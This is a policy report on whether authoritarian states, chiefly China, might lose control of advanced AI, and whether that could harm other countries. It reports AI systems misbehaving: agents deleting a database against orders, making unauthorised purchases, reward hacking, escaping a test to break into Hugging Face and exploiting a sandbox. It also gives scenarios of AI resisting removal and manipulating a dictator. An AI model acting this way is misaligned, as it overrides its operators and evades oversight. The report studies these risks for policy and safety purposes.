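# Loss of control over advanced AI in authoritarian states, and the risk to the rest of the world

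## Loss of control and the programmes in question

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and noted that most of the literature assumes by default that this would happen in the United States. But authoritarian states build advanced AI too, and a failure there could hurt people in countries with no say over how those states run their programmes. The questions are therefore whether such states are likely to lose control of their AI, and whether that failure, or a political crisis in such a state, would endanger the rest of the world.

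Most of the evidence comes from China, because its models come closer than those of any other authoritarian state to the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Little public information exists on military programmes, or on Russia and North Korea.

### What counts as loss of control

The definition with the broadest backing comes from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This wording includes failures that people could reverse only at extreme cost, whereas the 2025 edition's phrase "no clear path to regaining control" left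 it unclear whether those would count.

Other definitions include much less serious events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this covers a model that cheats on a test. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public sources, quotes an interviewed policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". Under the loosest usage, every country with chatbots loses control of AI every week, which makes it impossible to tell whether authoritarian states are worse at controlling it.

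Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, deal with this by grading failures on two scales: severity (how many people a failure harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Deviation is the lowest grade, where the harm is small and people can stop it easily. For example, a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. An example is a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and staff eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is permanent and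 affects all of humanity, with extinction as the main case.

The line between deviation and the bounded grade sits at about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a threshold taken from a 2011 US homeland security assessment and adjusted for inflation. This is a rough measure. Only 12 of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues found were concrete enough to plot (eight bounded, four strict), and they used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity, so the two scales always rise and fall together on their graph. A runaway copy of a model that did little damage but that nobody could switch off would be hard to place.

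Still, the grades are useful, and Apollo Research does not count deviation as loss of control. It uses the wider term "control failure" for any event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, however small the harm. Loss of control is the subset in which people cannot readily recover. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the same work, warns that failing to distinguish the grades leads governments to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

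*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. In an authoritarian state, a government that uses AI to censor and watch its citizens has taken control away from them, but the system is doing what its operators want. That may be a very bad outcome, but it is not loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, which requires that nobody has control.

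Bengio and colleagues also concentrate on active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, and set aside what they call passive loss of control, where people hand so many decisions to AI that their own influence dwindles. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and narrows its focus further to active cases that no human intended.

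The Safety Report says that active loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against its operators' wishes, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement may already be out of date, because two American models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, has seen since it began testing in 2023.

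### Some terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard because developers train a model instead of programming its behaviour directly, and the model can learn the wrong thing from its training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location.

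A model is reward hacking when it scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing the intended task. This is a nuisance in ordinary use and a bigger problem in safety testing, because evaluators who rely on the score may miss a dangerous ability until customers are already using the model.

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Its mistakes can go beyond the bad answers a chatbot might give and do direct damage, such as deleting a database.

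A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, which is why security specialists worry about the theft of weights and why publishing them is a consequential decision.

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone may download. Users can run them privately and adapt them, and researchers can study their internals. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor all use, ban abusive users or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, that users who host an open-weight model themselves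 can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

### Who builds the models

In this report, an authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections and whose rulers face no independent courts or press, whatever its ideology or friendliness to the West. China, Russia and North Korea meet this definition. So do the Gulf monarchies, some of which build their own models. For example, the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute released the open-weight Falcon-40B in 2023.

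Within such a state, it matters who builds the AI. A state-run programme is one that the government, the armed forces or the security services own or direct. In China, these programmes include military and security projects as well as state laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes much of its work. A state-supervised developer is a private company, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, that builds AI under a government's licensing, party or security oversight. The image of an authoritarian AI project as a secret ministry facility fits at least some state-run programmes, but it is a poor description of these companies.

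The strongest Chinese models that outsiders can test come from the companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. In its May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores about 152 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 about 150, against 159 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. When AISI looked for the open-weight models most likely to lead on hacking, it picked one from Z.ai and one from DeepSeek. A secret military model would not show up in these comparisons, but there is no public sign of one that matches the companies' best.

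Private ownership does not make a Chinese company independent of the party or the state. The Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work. State investment varies between companies. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Zhipu, now Z.ai, had raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a body under the internet regulator had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary, which does not train Alibaba's models. Small stakes of this type tend to carry outsized rights over the business. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund.

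Staff at Chinese AI companies are less free to travel than their American counterparts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. Both are press reports more than a year old. They show that the state regards the companies as strategic assets and wants to keep their people, but they do not show officials making the decisions about training and testing models that safety frameworks govern.

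### How far behind the frontier

The gap between Chinese models and the best American ones limits the danger, because a state can only lose control of systems it has. Most measurements of this gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

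Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models in general capabilities by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

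AISI found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched models released four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks. On a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on that test. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have. It also thinks its set-up slightly understated what the open-weight models can do.

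Later tests point to the upper end of that range or beyond. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. AISI had cautioned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the big jumps of spring 2026.

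So Chinese models are probably between four months and a little over half a year behind American ones, and the gap could widen. With a gap that short, Chinese models may well have next year whatever dangerous abilities American models have this year. However, capability is only one of the Safety Report's three factors. The lag doesn't show whether Chinese models are more or less inclined to misbehave, or how much access their operators give them.

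### Two kinds of instability

People who worry about AI in "unstable" authoritarian states can mean two quite different things, and the cause runs in opposite directions.

An AI failure can cause a political crisis. For example, an agent with access to the payments system or the power grid could malfunction, and a government that has staked its legitimacy on competence could be unable to fix it. How bad the crisis gets depends largely on where officials deployed the system and what permissions they gave it.

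Political upheaval can also disrupt a state's control of its AI. Even if the AI works properly and obeys orders, a coup, a contested succession or a civil war could leave rival factions holding the same data centres, or send engineers abroad with copies of the weights. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers for loss of control, misalignment and malfunction, and upheaval is neither. Chin and colleagues' account fits better because it includes cases where the body that sets the goals ceases to exist or can no longer agree on any.

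A malfunctioning agent and a coup can each contribute to the other, but better alignment would help with the first and do very little about the second.

### From a failure to harm abroad

Four conditions have to hold for the rest of the world to suffer. A failure has to occur, and the state where it begins has to fail to contain it. The failure also has to reach other countries, through networks, copied weights, weapons or economic shock, and do serious damage there.

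All four conditions are needed, so the overall probability is the product of each one's probability given that the earlier ones have been met. If each had an even chance, to use invented odds, all four would be met about one time in sixteen. It is easy to overlook this, show that a government is likely to have AI accidents, and then write as if global catastrophe followed. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and multiply four small probabilities as though they were independent. This would understate the risk, because a model capable enough to defeat containment at home is also more likely to cross a border and do damage on the other side.

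A deviation rarely gets past the second condition, because people can easily stop it where it starts. Bounded loss of control may stay within one region, even when it is devastating there. Strict loss of control meets the last two conditions by definition. Stix and colleagues point out that events in a single country could set it off, so every nation has an interest in how the others manage their systems.

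Open-weight models complicate the third condition because copies are already abroad before anything goes wrong. The operator of a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Toronto controls it and can turn it off, so that copy is not a Chinese failure that has escaped. But it has the same weights as the copies in Beijing, including any flaws from training.

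## The view that authoritarian states are the weak link

Some analysts think an AI disaster is most likely to begin in an authoritarian state. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that the danger of AI accidents was most severe in China and deserved at least as much concern as military rivalry. Both were then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

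Proponents of this view take Chernobyl as their model. The worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War came from a badly designed reactor and a series of mistakes by its operators at an obscure power station in Soviet Ukraine, not from the nuclear weapons that the superpowers worried about. The authorities then handled the accident badly.

Some of the disasters that Drexel and Kelley describe don't involve loss of control, such as trading systems causing a market crash, which people can reverse quickly, or cyberattacks spreading far beyond their target, as Russia's NotPetya malware did in 2017. But much of their argument is about what a government does after something has gone wrong, so it applies to control failures of any size. They think a failure is more likely in China and less likely to stay contained there.

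### Hidden mistakes

An official in a one-party state has little to gain from reporting bad news. Drexel and Kelley argue that in disasters from the Great Leap Forward to Covid-19, Chinese officials suppressed troubling information because they could lose their positions for passing it upwards. If the same thing happened with AI, an official who noticed an agent behaving oddly in a city's payments system might say nothing and hope that the problem went away. The delay could give the agent time to copy itself from one server to a thousand, which would make it much harder to stop.

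People outside the hierarchy are unlikely to correct the mistake either. After a train derailed in Ohio in February 2023 and sent up a plume of toxic chemicals, state legislators began work on new safety rules. Drexel and Kelley think accidents rarely lead to such reforms in China, because the government keeps so many of them out of the news. They call the result "disaster amnesia". The public cannot demand reform after accidents it never heard about, and businesses that escape blame have little reason to become more careful. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection and rarely raise public awareness, which probably discourages others from trying.

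Hiding bad news makes an accident worse, and the lack of outside correction makes another one more likely. The second effect wouldn't matter after a strict loss of control, because no country could learn from it afterwards. But smaller failures would probably come first, and a country that hid them would lose the chance to treat them as warnings.

### Catching up

Drexel and Kelley also think that China takes more risks because it is behind. They argue that in contests between major powers, the challenger is often far more willing to take risks than the established leader. China wants to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a company or ministry under pressure to meet that goal might shorten its testing, or give an AI agent access to important systems before the agent is ready.

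Their example from another field is He Jiankui, the scientist who secretly edited the genes of human embryos and announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He expected praise in China and at first received it. But the government imprisoned him after an international outcry, so the case is also evidence that Beijing will punish recklessness once it becomes embarrassing.

One objection is that a country with weaker models has less dangerous ones. Drexel and Kelley answer that people can easily steal or copy advanced models and remove their safety features. The objection is also weaker than it was in 2023, because the best Chinese models are now only months behind the leading models. However, a smaller gap should also reduce the pressure to cut corners to catch up.

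CNAS has kept to this view. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote of the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China", which they blamed on the party's push for speed, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of information about accidents. Loss of control is only one of the 22 AI safety issues they list, so this is again a judgement about disasters in general. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel compared the main ways China and the United States affect catastrophic risk from AI: diplomacy, industry forums and their domestic safety cultures. He thought China's safety culture was probably the greatest danger of these, despite the government's regulations, and concluded that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible.

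This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument about challengers. If being behind makes China reckless, falling further behind should make it more reckless, although with weaker models. Drexel argues for a bigger lead on the grounds that near-equality would probably set off a race to the bottom. That may be right, but both countries would take risks in such a race. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union each took potentially catastrophic risks during the Cold War. Pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times, and early-warning systems in both countries reported nuclear attacks that had not happened. Criminal groups have also stolen and used cyberweapons that the American government developed.

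### A ruler who trusts the wrong adviser

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in his book *Nexus* (2024) that dictatorships are much more exposed than democracies to AI systems that gain power by manipulating people. In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he said that an AI that had learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies, whereas in a dictatorship it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

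Harari points out that autocrats have usually had more to fear from their own subordinates than from democratic revolutions, and that some subordinates have turned their rulers into puppets. A subordinate can do this by controlling what an isolated ruler hears. An AI that summarised a dictator's intelligence reports and flagged which generals might be disloyal would have the same opportunity.

SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* highlights Harari's description of dictators as the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI. This matters to the rest of humanity because an AI that controlled a ruler could also use the state's money, data centres and weapons. It would not need to escape, because the ruler would be protecting it.

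But opportunity is only one of the three factors in the Safety Report's account of loss of control. The AI would also need the ability to deceive a suspicious politician for months or years, and the inclination to do so. If a ruler relied too heavily on a system with no such inclination, this would be passive loss of control at most, and it might be bad government rather than loss of control.

Harari himself says rulers might avoid the trap because no dictator wants to build a system stronger than he is that he cannot control. Rulers who fear their subordinates often set rival security services to watch one another, and they could do the same with AI advisers, although this would work badly if the rivals all used the same model. The weak-link argument is strongest for a personal dictatorship. In a party-state with a large bureaucracy, many officials would see the AI's advice and have their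 own reasons to resent its influence. Democracies also concentrate some powers. For example, an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

Harari also fears that bots could make democratic debate impossible, and he thinks AI might help centralised states process the information that overwhelmed Soviet officials. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) are more sceptical about the second possibility. In *Spirals of Delusion*, they argue that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous. This could happen if officials already hide bad news, because a model trained on their reports will repeat whatever they falsified, and the ruler may trust the model more than he trusted them.

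### Loyalty without fear

Authoritarian governments are used to controlling people by threatening them. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that threats will not work on AI agents, because a state cannot imprison them or frighten them into confessing, and they can move or multiply very quickly. Philosophy Now's review of Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* also notes that nobody can send an AI to the gulag. Veitch adds that a state cannot rely on positive feelings, such as loyalty to the nation or the party. An agent can simulate loyalty, but he thinks authoritarian governments will soon find that the simulation is of little use.

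Veitch is right that threats do not work on software, but this does not seem to be a special problem for authoritarian states, since developers everywhere try to control models through training, testing and limits on access. The argument would have some force if officials who were used to obedience assumed that an AI would obey them too, and neglected the technical work of controlling it. Veitch offers no evidence that they do. He is no more hopeful about democracies, and calls it delusional to expect their institutions to keep the power of AI and the companies behind it in check.

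A dictator might even prefer an AI without feelings, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and an AI weapon that worked as its operators intended would not. But this gives rulers a reason to replace distrusted people with systems they do not understand, which is how Harari's scenario would begin. Threats also still work on the engineers, who are most likely to notice that something is wrong.

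### How much one weak programme matters

A weak link matters most when one failure anywhere is enough to hurt everyone. In an example with invented numbers, five AI programmes each have an independent 2% chance of a serious failure over some period. The chance of at least one failure is then 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If one of the five is careless and has a 10% chance instead, the overall chance rises to 17.0%. Without that programme, the other four would still have a 7.8% chance of at least one failure.

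| Programmes (invented numbers) | Chance of at least one failure, if independent | Chance of at least one failure, if a single shared flaw causes them all |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Four at 2%, one at 10% | 17.0% | 10% |
| Four at 2% | 7.8% | 2% |
| Four that never fail, one at 10% | 10.0% | 10% |

If failures are independent, the careless programme is a good one to make safer first. Reducing its chance of failure to 2% would lower the total risk slightly more than making the other four programmes perfectly safe.

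But 7.8% is a high chance of catastrophe, and it would remain even if the careless programme were run by the only authoritarian state with advanced AI and that state gave it up. The number of programmes matters as well as how careful each one is, since five careful ones are together about as dangerous as one careless one. If an authoritarian programme is five times as risky as a democratic one, but there are five times as many democratic ones, the two groups are about equally worrying.

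The calculation also assumes that every failure is equally harmful. If a lagging programme has a 10% chance of failure, but only one in ten of its failures would do serious harm abroad, its chance of causing such harm is 1%. A leading programme with a 2% chance of failure poses the same risk if half of its failures would do serious harm abroad. Drexel and Kelley accept part of this point. They say that disasters could happen anywhere, and that the United States in particular faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new capabilities.

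Failures may not be independent, either. Developers borrow one another's methods and sometimes train on the output of one another's models, so the same flaw could turn up in several countries. In the extreme case, a single shared flaw causes every failure, and the careful programmes fail only when the careless one does. The chance of a failure somewhere then falls from 17.0% to 10%, all of it from the careless programme, which supports the weak-link view more than independence does. But the failures that do happen are much worse, because all the programmes can fail together, leaving none to help the others. Five independent programmes, each with a 2% chance of failure, would all fail in the same period about three times in a billion, whereas five with a shared flaw would do so 2% of the time.

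One programme's carelessness could also make the others careless. If competition raised the risk at each of the four careful programmes from 2% to 4%, the total risk, assuming independent failures, would rise from 17.0% to 23.6%. How much this supports the weak-link view depends on which programmes are pressuring the others to hurry. The danger grows whether an American company skips tests because it fears China or a Chinese company skips them because it is chasing the Americans.

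### Public optimism and laboratory practice

The invented 10% is based on the assumption that Chinese developers are more careless, which Drexel and Kelley need to show. Part of their evidence is an Ipsos survey published in 2022, in which nearly four out of five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. This is weak evidence of how companies test their models, because the public does not decide when a model is ready. A developer with enthusiastic customers might be less afraid of a backlash, but could still be careful. Drexel and Kelley also mention surveys suggesting that engineers in American AI laboratories may be more safety-conscious than the American public, but they cite no such survey of Chinese engineers.

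Kelley conceded in Webster's interview that optimism alone does not necessarily make China more dangerous. She put more weight on what she thinks explains the optimism, including a loose safety culture and the censorship of past disasters. This argument is better, but it still needs evidence from AI laboratories. Industrial accidents and epidemics provide only indirect evidence about them.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, the way China's AI community views and discusses safety had also shifted significantly over the previous two years. In the interview, Kelley had said that relatively few people in China were warning about AI, and Drexel had doubted their influence. By 2025 China had a body, CnAISDA, that represents the country abroad on AI safety and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among its leading figures Fu Ying, a former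 vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Carnegie considers its leaders' claim to have government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. These developments make it harder to describe Chinese worries about AI as marginal. But the involvement of eminent advisers is not much better evidence than opinion polls of what happens when a company tests a model.

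### The same faults in democracies

Several of the arguments also apply to secretive companies in democracies. An employee whose shares will be worth more after a successful launch has a reason to keep quiet about a failed test. A founder who controls enough votes can overrule everyone else. A company that has fallen behind its rivals may cut its testing short. The threat of prison won't deter these companies' models any more than it will deter Chinese ones.

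The real difference is that authoritarian states by definition lack independent courts and a free press. These institutions can force a company to answer for a failure, but only if they find out about it. Veitch cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that trade-secret laws shield technology companies from public review, and that governments are reluctant to reveal how the surveillance systems they buy from those companies work. A journalist in California can publish what a former employee tells her, which a journalist in Hangzhou often cannot do, but she still needs someone to talk to her.

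The leading Chinese companies are more open than their American rivals in that they publish the weights of many of their best models, so outsiders can test those models for dangerous behaviour without needing permission. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights whether something went wrong inside the company before release, or whether anyone there reported it.

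## Three other views, and the points in dispute

Many people who worry about loss of control think it makes little difference which government a developer answers to. Chinese officials tend to believe that a capable state can manage the danger, and some people in China's industry doubt that their models are advanced enough to pose it yet. Other writers are more afraid that a dictator will keep control of his AI than that he will lose it.

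### No one knows how to control it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher argue that AI companies are on course to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every activity of strategic importance. They say the companies have almost no understanding of how such systems would work and no reliable way to steer them. They think that by default superintelligence would disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction.

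This argument applies wherever the developer is, because engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco train models in much the same way, and neither can check what goals a model has learned.

Barnett and Scher describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rate the risk of loss of control as high if governments continue to regulate companies lightly, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and low only if the world builds the means to halt frontier development and then uses them. The fourth possibility is a national project in which the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. They rate the risk as high here too, although a democracy would run the project, with centralised safeguards and few copies of the models in other hands. Drexel's advice to extend the American lead as far as possible could easily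 end in a project like this.

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and a reader who thinks alignment is easier than they do will not share them. How much a careless programme adds to the risk depends on how hard alignment is. With the invented numbers in the previous section, one careless programme among five raised the chance of at least one failure from 9.6% to 17.0%. If alignment were so hard that a careful programme had a 60% chance of failing and a careless one had a 90% chance, five careful programmes would have a 99.0% chance of at least one failure, and making one of them careless would raise it only to 99.7%. If the careless programme shut down altogether, the chance would still be 97.4%.

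The disagreement between MIRI and the weak-link view is largely about how much difference caution can make. MIRI's argument is about superintelligence, and is weaker for smaller failures. If an AI agent locked hospital staff out of their systems, it would matter a great deal whether officials admitted it that day or a month later.

This view also holds that racing makes every developer careless. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a statement reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly and "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear.

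Coxon is a good source on how two American companies behave, but he did not compare them with Chinese companies. His account of what executives tell the press also suggests that American companies play down bad news, although no one censored his post, which reached about 172 million views.

Politicians in both countries cite the other country as a reason not to slow down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-backed Global Times, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. The Greek news site enikos.gr, in *Κίνα* ("China"), reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that the Chinese government did not want to endanger its progress in catching up.

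In another Global Times article, Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, some Chinese experts also warn that no winner of an AI race could escape its risks. They use this warning to argue against American policy, but Barnett and Scher would agree with the warning itself.

If MIRI is right, the type of government matters in a different way. A worldwide halt would fail if one major state carried on in secret, so other countries would need a way to check whether an authoritarian government was complying.

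### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, supported him. Amodei wanted China to cooperate, but he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over authoritarian states. He wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

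Chinese officials and newspapers responded mainly to his remarks about China. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo says that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" will hamper global governance of AI. He was answering a Reuters question about the slowdown and did not say whether he thought AI could escape human control.

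The state-run China Daily called the Americans' proposal "a coordinated play" in an editorial that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes at length. The editorial said the companies wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' later *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for restraint were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to go public.

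The criticism of the companies' motives is fair, since they would benefit from a slowdown that held back their cheapest competitors. But their commercial interest does not make the warning wrong, and newspapers owned or backed by the Chinese state have an interest in dismissing it.

The Global Times editorial quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also said that excluding China from global AI innovation would significantly increase the "risks of loss of control". One incident fits this claim. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face said it had investigated the intrusion with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. Without Chinese models, this American failure would have been slightly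 harder to deal with. However, this is an argument for open-weight models from any country, and such models carry their own risks.

The Chinese government also took the danger more seriously than its spokesman's answer might suggest. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that a Chinese standards body released a new AI safety framework on the day he spoke. In it, the body notes a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and calls for vigilance in case the technology outruns human control. Amodei had cited the same process as a reason for caution. Xi Jinping has also said that people must keep AI under their control.

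Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety group based in Beijing and Singapore, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume, enikos.gr reported. That same week, Donald Trump dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity as a hoax. On whether the danger is real, Amodei was therefore closer to Beijing than to his own president. China disagrees with Amodei mostly about who would set the pace and who would gain from it.

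### Governable, or not yet dangerous

According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology that a state can govern through technical standards, regulation and oversight. They have some evidence that the state can restrain the industry. In 2023 Chinese companies held back several major chatbots for months, until the internet regulator's rules took effect. If the government can delay a whole industry's products, it should find it easier to stop a dangerous product.

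But controls at release come too late to stop some failures. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when a regulator that only controls what reaches the public would have had no chance to intervene. Beijing has also been pushing since early 2026 to put AI into every industry. The Safety Report's third condition for loss of control is a deployment that gives the system an opportunity, and this policy will create many such deployments.

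Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Tse is well placed to judge, because Concordia helps Chinese laboratories write safety frameworks and sits on national standards committees, though this work also makes him part of the system he describes.

In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) explains the Chinese ranking in more detail. Chan says that policymakers worry more about political and social risks: deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, users who become dependent on chatbots, or a mass movement strong enough to bring down the Communist Party. They worry less about AI as a threat to humanity's existence because they think self-improving AI that could run out of control is a long way off. China has less computing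 power than the United States and has progressed more slowly, so this belief is not unreasonable. It also explains why a slowdown has little appeal in Beijing.

These priorities could leave gaps, because tests that catch a chatbot criticising the party may be of very little use for assessing an agent that copies itself to another server. But a party that fears disorder also has a strong reason to prevent AI failures that would cause it. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published in The Korea Times, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Xi's interest in maintaining order offers an opening for cooperation, but that the opening is narrowing.

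Kelley attributed the Chinese public's optimism about AI partly to censorship. Tse gave a different explanation in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He pointed to his parents, who were born in Fujian province around the 1960s. In their lifetimes, China's income per person has grown more than 140-fold and extreme poverty has almost disappeared. People with that experience have good reason to expect new technology to improve their lives. Tse also mentioned a survey in which Chinese respondents thought that highly capable AI might threaten humanity's existence but wanted developers to build it anyway, because they considered the risks largely controllable. They had evidently heard of the danger, which weakens the case that censorship explains their optimism. Both explanations could be partly true.

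The podcast's host concluded from the interview that China was not in a reckless race. He noted that it had declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips when Washington allowed their sale, which would be strange for a country that wanted the most powerful AI above all else. The refusal would make more sense if Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers so that it could race better later.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has suggested that China does not face the danger yet. Huawei is the country's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced AI. He says in The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* that American companies, with their massive computing power, may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He thinks the Chinese may need to "speed up their pace" until they can perceive it too, while balancing development against risk.

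This argument is sensible in that it is hard to study a fault that your own models are too weak to show, and safety methods that work on a weak model may fail on a strong one. However, developers can learn about a danger without reproducing it. OpenAI said that same week that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and Chinese engineers can read those disclosures. Xu also has a commercial interest in faster development, which would increase demand for what Huawei sells.

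Even if his argument were true today, it would not hold for long, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

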